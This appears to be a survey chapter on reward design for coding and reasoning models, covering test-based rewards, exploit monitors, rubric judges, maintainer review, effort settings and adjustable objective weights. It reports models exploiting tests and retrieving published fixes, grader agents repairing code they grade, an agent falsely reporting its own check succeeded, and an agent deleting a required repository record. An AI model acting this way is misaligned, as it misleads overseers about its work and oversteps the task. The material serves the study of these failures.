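A model can also earn the reward by exploiting the tests. It might look up the published solution, alter the tests, or write code that works only for the examples it can see. The Qwen team blocked several of these exploits, for instance by removing later changes from each project's history. After that, attempts in which the model tampered with tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so tampering no longer seemed to help. Attempts in which it retrieved a solution made up only 4% of the total, but they passed 72% of the time, and reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common.

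The team therefore added a behaviour monitor. It compares the log of each attempt (commands, network access, edits) with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when it finds a match. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts and adds any new exploits to the list.

Averaged across three benchmarks, the share of tasks passed using an exploit fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The report's introduction attributes these changes to both the quality judge and the monitor, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The last column of the table is the sum of clean and exploited passes.

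| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Exploited passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the model that cheated more.

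The rise in clean solutions from 40% to 61% is harder to interpret. The unmonitored model could probably have solved some of the tasks without the exploits it used, so the rise combines less use of exploits with any improvement in skill. The figures also come from the same monitor that set the penalties, so any exploit missing from its list would have counted as a clean pass and gone unpenalized in training.

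The monitor adds a rule about how to work that the tests did not contain. In training, it makes sense to penalise searching for an existing fix, because the search can reveal the answer. But in ordinary engineering work, finding that someone has already fixed the same bug saves time. If the model carries the training rule into ordinary use, it may be reluctant to search for existing fixes when deployers would want it to.

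The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers must keep revising their checks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which earlier versions of the company's coding model helped strengthen the checks for later ones. With each revision, the reward depends more on the model developer's decisions and less on those of the open-source contributors who wrote the original tests.

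### Rubrics for what tests leave out

The Qwen team judges a reward by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. *Scalability* is whether the developer can produce it cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intention it reflects. *Robustness* is whether it stays accurate on unusual inputs and when a model is training to maximise it. In the team's assessment, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. Language models acting as judges are scalable and more faithful, but a model in training can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

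A developer might accept a less robust reward for web pages because a page can run without errors and still look terrible. For these tasks, the team gave a language model screenshots, the code and a checklist averaging 26 items per task. About 38% of the items concerned function, 19% content, 13% visual quality and 13% layout, and the rest covered user experience and technical quality. If every item counts equally, these percentages act as trade-off weights chosen by whoever wrote the checklist.

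The checklist also changed human judgments. People agreed with one another more when they used it, partly because they became less likely to favour a page that looked impressive but didn't work. That is probably an improvement, but it means their ratings reflected the checklist's priorities as well as their own.

The rubric judge's ranking of eight models correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91, where 1 would be identical). But when comparing two individual pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain part of this. Jha's experts and crowdworkers also agreed on how to rank models while disagreeing about individual responses, so a good ranking is weak evidence that a judge will reward individual responses well.

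Models trained with judges that saw only code and screenshots also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team addressed this with an interactive judge, in which a language model plans a sequence of clicks and other actions, software carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores what happened. With this judge, output length stayed stable. Using it to select training examples raised a model's score on an internal human evaluation from 78 to 84.

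To grade whole programs written from a specification, the team used an agent that writes its own checklist and tests the code. Early versions sometimes repaired the code they were supposed to grade, or made excuses for failed tests. The researchers chose the agent's instructions by measuring how closely its scores matched results from the original projects' test suites. This is a sensible way to catch a careless grader, but it doesn't reward the grader for noticing qualities that the tests omit.

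### Feedback from working engineers

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers, because the intention is theirs. The team collected about 125,000 working sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. The engineers rarely gave scores, so a Qwen model read and labelled each of their replies. "No, revert it" and rephrasing the same request both count as disapproval. Accepting the work and moving on can count as approval.

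Excluding the opening requests, the model labelled 76.6% of replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. It also recorded whether each complaint was fair, for example when an engineer objected to something the assistant had done exactly as instructed.

Each labelled reply applies to the stretch of work before it, $S_k$. The training method compares how likely the new policy and the starting model are to produce that stretch:

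$$a_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - z,$$

where $y_t$ is a token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $z$ is a running average of the same sum over other stretches. Training raises $a_k$ where the engineer approved and lowers it where the engineer objected. The model simply learns to imitate the neutral stretches.

The researchers compared this with imitating all the work in the sessions regardless of the replies. The share of tasks solved rose from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, and from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified. When the model failed a task on SWE-bench Verified, it also wasted less effort and explained the problem more clearly, according to a language-model judge.

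A simpler approach, leaving out the stretches that engineers had rejected, averaged 37.2% on three SWE-bench tests, compared with 41.8% for imitating everything. Even rejected work evidently contained useful examples of programming, and the model needed a way to learn what was wrong with it.

This adds the preferences of experienced engineers at one company, as interpreted by one of that company's models. A beginner might want more explanation, and a small firm might accept rougher code to get it sooner. Engineers who fix a mistake by hand without complaining leave no complaint to label. The main results are mostly pass rates, so they show that the feedback made the model better at solving tasks but give much less evidence about whether it learned the engineers' tastes. Unlike the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update, though, many of these replies came from people who could see whether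 the program worked.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Researchers can find out how much tests omit by showing passing patches to a project's maintainers, who decide what enters it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five language models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

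The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. METR found only one such case among the 27 issues where the maintainers also reviewed failing patches. People had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, so tests for the unfiltered tasks in a training pipeline probably reject valid solutions more often.

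To adjust for inconsistent reviewing, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scored 50%. The average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. If reviewers also sometimes accept bad patches by mistake, the adjusted rates are too high.

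These results come from older systems, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a review as a human contributor normally would. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover correctness and whether the patch breaks existing features, passes the project's style checks, includes meaningful tests, stays within its proper scope and is well written. Programs check some criteria and language models judge others.

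The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers and assigns the weights. If $c_k$ is 1 when a patch meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{if the patch meets every blocker,}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Elegant code cannot make up for failing a blocking criterion, but the remaining criteria can offset one another. Each project's maintainer decides which criteria are blocking, so this scheme can express different trade-offs for different projects, which an ordinary pass or fail cannot.

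One task required the model to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so a test of the output would have passed. The code still failed a blocker criterion, because if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. This criterion benefits the programmers who will maintain the project, who are seldom the ones who asked for the change.

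Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if an instruction mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent should fix it in both places. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found subtle flaws in the merged change. The benchmark therefore sets a higher standard than the projects applied at the time.

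When Cognition released the new version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Cognition's own SWE-2, which was trained on a pass-or-fail reward minus a penalty for cost, dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. The larger tasks probably explain part of both drops. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, so on average at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have met every blocker.

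Using these criteria as a training reward would take 40 hours of expert time per task, so a developer could afford few tasks. A model might also learn to exploit the language-model graders. But developers can still use the criteria to measure whether a model trained on cheaper tests has learned the habits that maintainers want.

### The case for tests, and their hidden costs

Tests have several advantages over raters. Raters often disagree, whereas a well-built test suite gives the same result every time it runs on the same patch. It costs little to run, and a confident or flattering explanation doesn't change its result. Anyone can also read and correct a test, which is much harder to do with a preference encoded in a reward model's parameters.

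The agreement is partly an illusion, though, because tests leave out most of the questions that make maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge. That disagreement is evident in the 68% acceptance rate. Leaving those questions out is often reasonable for a bug with a clear correct behaviour, but less so for a change that mainly affects the people who have to maintain the code.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that verifiable rewards work but argue that developers often overstate the gains. Some comparisons give the trained model many attempts at each problem and the original model only a few. When both get the same number of attempts, several well-known improvements shrink or disappear. Other studies in their review found that trained models reached solutions the original model could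 not reach by sampling alone, so training seems to do more than select among existing abilities in at least some cases.

Tu and colleagues also describe problems that a test score does not show, including overconfidence and poorer attention to instructions in long answers. Their clearest evidence is that, on a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had undergone extensive reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence matched its accuracy better, but it did only modestly well on the extra questions it attempted.

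Training a model to imitate worked reasoning was evidently enough to produce nearly the whole drop in unanswered questions. Among models with 32 billion parameters, the original left 2,492 questions unanswered, one trained by imitation left 76, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. All three were right about 17% of the time on the questions they had in common. Tu and colleagues agree that the problem isn't unique to verifiable rewards. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and factual questions, so the size of the problem in coding agents is uncertain.

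The incentive is the same in code, however. A standard check gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of passing is worth making. An agent that stops to report that a request is ambiguous earns no more than one that submits a broken patch. A developer can change this by charging a penalty $c$ for a wrong answer while a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

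$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 9$, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, which might suit a hospital's medication software. A start-up building a prototype might prefer $c = 0.5$, which lowers the threshold to one third, since a failed attempt does it little harm. Both could use the same test suite, because they differ in how much harm a mistake would do, which no test of the code can measure.

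## Effort settings: trading speed and cost against rigour

The hospital and the start-up also have to decide how much time and money to spend on avoiding mistakes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They usually make fewer errors when they write more, but every token takes time and costs money. Many developers therefore offer an effort setting, with levels such as "low" and "high", that controls how much computation a model uses on a task. Speed and rigour are both fairly easy to measure, so they are a good test of whether a trade-off can differ between deployments.

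### One price of time for everyone

A reward for correctness alone puts no limit on length. The simplest remedy is to subtract something for every token:

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell(y).$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the number of tokens, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the model may give up to save a token.

Suppose a quick run uses 2,000 tokens and is right 70% of the time, while a careful run uses 20,000 and is right 85% of the time. At $0.01 per thousand tokens, the quick run costs $0.02 and the careful one $0.20. The cost of an error at which the two are equally good is

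$$\frac{0.20-0.02}{0.85-0.70} = 1.20.$$

The careful run therefore pays only if an error costs more than $1.20. Someone who wants a first draft of an email can fix most errors in seconds and is better off with the quick run. If an error in a medication dose costs $1,000, the careful run saves $150 on average for an extra 18 cents. At 100 tokens a second, the careful run also takes three minutes longer. If someone who earns $30 an hour is waiting for the result, the delay costs another $1.50 and raises the threshold to $11.20.

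With a fixed $\lambda$, the developer makes this decision for every user. The reward is higher for the careful run when $18{,}000\,\lambda$ is less than 0.15, or $\lambda$ is below about $8.3\times10^{-6}$. That limit is the price of a token divided by the break-even cost of an error, so by choosing $\lambda$ the developer also chooses one cost of error for all users. The model can still learn to work longer on problems where length improves accuracy more, but training gives it no incentive to work longer where errors do more harm.

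The deduction also applies to wrong answers, which can teach a model to give up. At $\lambda = 8.3\times10^{-6}$, a run of 20,000 tokens loses 0.17, so the policy gets a higher expected reward by quitting at once if its chance of success is below 17%. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose reward avoids this problem. A successful run of $n$ tokens earns 1 up to a free allowance of $N$ tokens and $1-\alpha\ln(n/N)$ beyond it, while a failed run has no length penalty. Each doubling of length past the allowance reduces the reward by the same amount, but the penalty is still the same for every user.

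Researchers have also made the penalty depend on the problem. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that adjusts the penalty to how often the model solves each problem. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge code and penalised a long attempt only if it scored well and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem shared the top score, which spared rare successes on hard problems. In a comparison run with a continuous penalty, the median response shrank from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. These methods adjust for how hard a problem is but not for who needs the answer.

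### Putting a length or a price in the prompt

To let users choose, training has to vary the trade-off and include the choice in the model's input. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, drawing the number $n$ at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y) - \alpha\,\lvert n-\ell(y)\rvert, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003,$$

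so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. The user chooses the length, while the developer still chooses how much accuracy the model may sacrifice to hit it.

This version has an odd consequence. A model that finds the answer in 200 tokens still earns more by continuing to 2,000. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the number as a maximum:

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n-\ell(y))+0.5,\;0,\;1\big).$$

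The clip function keeps its value between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong one earns nothing. A correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one.

On mathematics, the first version's average length was within about 3% of the requested length, though individual answers were typically off by 18%. On general-knowledge questions, the average was off by about 40%. Each doubling of length raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512. The second version matched the accuracy of a comparable model trained without a length target. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two rewards in a larger model, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

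A length budget works well for a deployer who knows how long a task should take. Often nobody does, and then it makes more sense to set a price. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that receives an effort number $b$ from 1 to 100 in its instructions. During training, the reward for a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens falls by

$$\min\Big\{C,\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\Big\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau},$$

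where $L$ is a reference length and $C$ caps the deduction. Higher effort makes tokens cheaper. Training compares each response only with others at the same effort level, so a short low-effort answer never competes with a long high-effort one.

If $p(\ell)$ is the chance of having solved the problem after $\ell$ tokens, the best point to stop is where

$$p'(\ell) = \frac{k(b)}{L}.$$

Up to that point, another token adds more to the chance of success than it costs. DeepSeek's researchers assume that the benefit of further reasoning shrinks exponentially, $p'(\ell) = a\,e^{-\ell/s}$. Solving for the length gives

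$$\ell^{*}(b) = s\ln\frac{aL}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b-b_{\min}),$$

so each additional point of effort adds the same number of tokens, and more of them on problems where progress is slow (a large $s$). Once the deduction reaches its cap, further tokens are free and the formula no longer applies.

The ratio $k(b)/L$ is equivalent to $\lambda$, the token price divided by the cost of an error, so raising $b$ by $\tau$ has the same effect as multiplying the assumed cost of an error by $e$, or about 2.7. A setting that works this way is close to what the hospital and the start-up need. But DeepSeek's customers choose between "low", "high" and "max", which stand for 50, 75 and 100, and they can't tell from these names what cost of error is assumed at each level.

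On eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, raising the effort number from 25 to 100 made responses two to three times as long. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on a very hard set of mathematics problems, but by only 1.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the model worked as a coding agent, its runs grew longer with each increase in effort, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at some of them.

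The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both a token budget and a length penalty. The effort setting determines the budget, and a run that exhausts it receives no reward for correctness. Within the budget, the penalty increases linearly with length, so the shorter of two correct solutions receives a higher reward.

### What customers are told

According to OpenAI's guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its example, effort guides "how much to think" and lower levels favour speed. Anthropic describes its setting as controlling how many tokens Claude uses, which trades thoroughness against token efficiency. In an earlier version of its guide, Anthropic recommended high effort for difficult coding problems and any task where quality mattered most.

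"High" effort on one model need not correspond to "high" on another, because models implement effort settings differently. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, point out that one open model learned to follow effort keywords, another has its reasoning cut off at a limit, and a third learned from specialists with different length penalties.

Customers also have trouble learning from experience how much reasoning effort they need, because when a run succeeds they can't tell whether a cheaper one would have succeeded too. Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyers can't tell how much of it they needed even after receiving it. For example, a driver whose mechanic replaces three parts can tell that the car runs, but not whether one part would have been enough.

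### Eight models at every level

Sun and colleagues ran the same tasks at different effort levels, keeping the prompts and agent software fixed. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four models with downloadable weights: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts at each level |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 10 |
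| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agents using a command line) | 89 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (agents repairing software) | 44 | 1 |

The researchers counted all input and output tokens, including hidden reasoning, at published prices. Input adds to the cost because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. In a separate calculation, they added the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. The highest level they tested for the OpenAI and Anthropic models was "xhigh", because "max" was too expensive.

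More effort usually raised the overall score. On AIME, GPT-5.6-luna rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. But GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and only 73 at xhigh, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved.

Luck could easily explain that drop. If each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to favour either level, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Even when more effort helps overall, a model will normally fail some tasks that it solved at low effort. If every task had a 70% chance of success at low effort and 85% at high effort, and the runs were independent, a model would still solve about one task in ten at low effort but not at high effort.

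Sun and colleagues checked their findings on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer software tasks with four published runs per task at each effort level. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at xhigh, but the researchers report that such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance. The evidence suggests that paying for a higher level doesn't guarantee a better result on a single run. It doesn't show that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

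### Paying more for the same pass

The results on cost are firmer. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not have improved the score. The average cost of these tasks was up to 42 times higher at the most expensive level than at the cheapest. Typical increases on agentic tasks were smaller. GPT-5.6-sol's cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because model calls per task nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. On DeepSWE, average costs rose with every step up in effort for all five models tested.

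Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, where it averaged 5.4 calls. Evidently it planned each step less and needed more steps to compensate.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort works like a multiplier on computation, even for easy tasks. But *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two reasoning models and found that, on arithmetic, they wrote almost the same amount at every effort level, as if the setting were only an upper limit. The tasks may explain much of the difference. A model has little left to do once it finishes a sum, whereas an agent working on software can always run another test.

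The factor of 42 comes from tasks that every effort level solves, and the score records only a pass or a fail, so the extra effort is bound to look wasted. High effort might still have produced better code without changing the pass rate, since METR's maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed.

### More searching and more checking

GPT-5.6-sol also looked for existing answers more often at higher effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, each project's history contained the published fix, and the model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

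Without access to the fixes, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its rate at low effort under those conditions. In the original version, xhigh had scored 16 points higher than low. Other models still gained from effort in the corrected version, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max. With 44 tasks, each of these rates has a margin of error of about 14 points. The benchmark also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which puts high effort at a disadvantage.

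Some deployers will welcome this searching, but a company that needs original code for legal reasons may not. Users who raise the effort level to get more careful reasoning may also get more searching that they did not ask for.

All eight models also checked their work more at high effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, whether they passed a task at the two effort levels compared or failed it at both. Sun and colleagues measured this by having Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs.

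Models that checked more did not always check the right things. In a Terminal-Bench task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level. At its highest level, it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the task required it to keep.

### Starting low and escalating after a failure

A deployer who can recognise a wrong answer doesn't have to choose a level in advance. In the worked example, suppose a reliable check catches the 30% of quick runs that fail, and only those tasks get a careful run. The average cost is

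$$0.02 + 0.30\times0.20 = 0.08$$

dollars, compared with 0.20 for always being careful. Accuracy is at least as high, provided the careful run solves half or more of the tasks that the quick run missed.

Sun and colleagues call this strategy naïve laddering and used their recorded runs to work out how it would have performed. For every model and benchmark, starting at the lowest reasoning level and retrying failures once at the highest did at least as well as always using the highest. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, or 26.3% with waiting time included. Laddering raised costs on that benchmark for four of the eight models, including an 88.3% increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

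Laddering has a higher success rate partly because it gives a failed task a second attempt, while the fixed strategy allows only one. On the benchmarks with one run per level, laddering is counted as solving every task that either level solved, so it could not have done worse. The researchers therefore used the repeated DeepSWE runs to compare strategies that all allow a retry. The last column divides the extra cost of starting at the highest level by the extra success it brings, as in the worked example.

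| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest | Cost of a failure at which starting high pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | about $0.90 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | about $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | about $16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | about $73 |
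| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | about $127 |

(GLM-5.2 has no "low" level, so it started at "high". The highest level was "max" for GLM-5.2 and "xhigh" for the others.)

When each starting setting allows the same number of retries, starting at high effort solves the most tasks and costs the most. The thresholds are rough because some depend on small differences in success, and they exclude waiting time. But they range from under a dollar to over a hundred dollars, so the same deployer might sensibly start at low effort with one model and high effort with another.

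The strategy depends on a trustworthy check from outside the model, such as a good test suite for software. A dose calculation often has no such check unless a pharmacist repeats it, so the deployer with the most to lose may be unable to escalate this way. Letting the model choose its own effort level from the task description is not yet a substitute, because in tests by Sun and colleagues it had no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random.

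Most of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to models and so has a commercial interest in how much computation customers buy. The lead author did the work during an internship there. The main advice is to buy less computation where possible, which runs against that interest, but a replication by people with no product to sell would still be useful.

### Higher cost without a matching gain in quality

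*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a designed experiment on more open-ended work. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, received data from a game in which networked players share letters to form words. The agents had to build a statistical model that predicted each player's next action or a simulator that reproduced whole games.

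The researchers did one run for each combination of the two agents, the two tasks, two quality measures per task, three effort levels, three choices of which games to hold back for scoring, and two amounts of training data. Of these 144 runs, 140 were valid. In the other four, the simulator broke the rules of the game too often.

From the lowest effort level to the highest, median token use, excluding cached text, rose from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex. Submitted programs grew from 165 lines for Claude Code and 127 for Codex to about 260 for both. Quality changed much less. The estimated trend was upward on all four quality measures, but effort had no statistically significant overall effect on any of them after correction for multiple tests. With so few runs, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

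He and colleagues also combined quality and cost into one number,

$$U = \tfrac12\,(q_1+q_2) - \tfrac12\,(c+t),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the scores on the two quality measures, and $c$ and $t$ are the logarithms of the dollar cost and running time. They put each on a common scale by dividing by its standard deviation. More effort lowered $U$ for both agents on every task and measure, and seven of the eight declines were statistically significant after correction.

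That result depends on the equal weights, which the researchers acknowledge are only one possible trade-off. The median Codex run cost $0.60. A laboratory that plans to use the resulting simulator for a year would hardly care if the run cost three times as much, and might accept that for a small gain in quality. The experiment gives good evidence that higher effort raised cost more than quality on these tasks, but whether the extra quality was worth the money depends on how the deployer weighs the two.

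The agents judged their own predictive models accurately but were often too optimistic about their simulators, and higher effort did not correct this. In one of the four discarded runs, an agent at maximum effort reported that its internal check had succeeded, but almost everything its simulator produced failed the evaluation.

### Which errors matter, what to check and when to ask

An effort setting specifies computation, either as an amount or as a price. It doesn't specify which errors the computation should prevent. If errors of type $j$ occur with probability $p_j$ and cost $c_j$, the deployer's expected loss is

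$$\sum_j c_j\,p_j.$$

More effort may lower some of these probabilities, but a reward for correctness counts all errors equally. Suppose the quick run gets 30% of answers wrong, with harmless rounding mistakes in 28% and tenfold overdoses in 2%, while the careful run gets 15% wrong, with rounding mistakes in 13% and tenfold overdoses in 2%. The careful run has half the error rate but the same risk of an overdose.

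The setting also leaves the model to decide what to check. A pharmacist might want it to confirm the units and the patient's weight first, but at high effort it could spend its extra tokens rechecking arithmetic that was already right. GLM-5.2's deleted record shows that a run can include more checks and still miss the one requirement that decides the outcome.

The effort setting also doesn't tell an agent when to stop and ask. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan holidays, make slides and decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most tasks succeeded, but the agents did not adapt well to different styles of collaboration and lacked the awareness of their own limits that collaboration requires. The study did not vary effort, but a single effort scale probably could not have solved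 the problem. One person may want rigorous work with no interruptions, while another wants the agent to confirm every assumption, and both would choose "high". They need another way to tell the agent which they want, such as separate rewards with adjustable weights or written instructions about priorities.

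## Adjustable weights: one model for several trade-offs

An effort setting controls how much a model computes, but many trade-offs in a reward are between qualities of the response itself. A developer can keep those qualities apart by training a separate reward for each one and combining them in a weighted sum:

$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

If the developer fixes the weights before training, every deployer gets the same trade-off. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let someone set the weights later. With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a single number is enough, because if helpfulness gets weight $w$, harmlessness gets $1-w$.

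### Three ways to serve many weights

The most direct way to offer several trade-offs is to train a separate policy for each weight, but every new weight then needs another training run and another copy of the model.

Merging takes less compute. The developer trains one policy for each objective and takes a weighted average of their parameters, $\theta(w)=w\,\theta_1+(1-w)\,\theta_2$, so two training runs cover every weight. But a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so the merged policy may not behave like one trained at weight $w$.

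The developer can also give the weight to the model as an input. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, wrote it at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the weights in the prompt and in the reward change together:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\big[r_w(x,y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which training draws the weights. The choice of $p$ matters. When Lee and colleagues drew weights mostly near an even balance, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Drawing more extreme weights restored it.

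Their own method shifts $p$ during training towards the weights where the policy's reward is currently lowest. It took about nine GPU-hours, a tenth of the compute needed to train a policy at each weight. Reward can also be low because an objective is hard, so the extra training may not go where the policy could improve most.

### Do the objectives conflict?

A control is useful only if the objectives compete. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether a developer can use two measurements to predict before training which objectives compete. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs, excluding ties, on which the two objectives favour different responses. For the second, a reward model scores the starting model's answers to 400 prompts on both objectives, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

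Human raters had scored the responses in one of their datasets, HelpSteer, and GPT-4 had scored those in the other, UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with a second objective and trained a policy at each of five or six weights, using a variant of direct preference optimisation. If $g$ is the gap in score that the policy implies between two responses, training fits

$$\frac{g-(1-w)\,m}{w}$$

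to the helpfulness choices, where $m$ is the gap according to a reward model for the second objective. If a gap of $h$ would fit the helpfulness choices alone, the result is $g=w\,h+(1-w)\,m$, which is the weighted sum.

| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both scores clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
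| HelpSteer: complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: following instructions | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |

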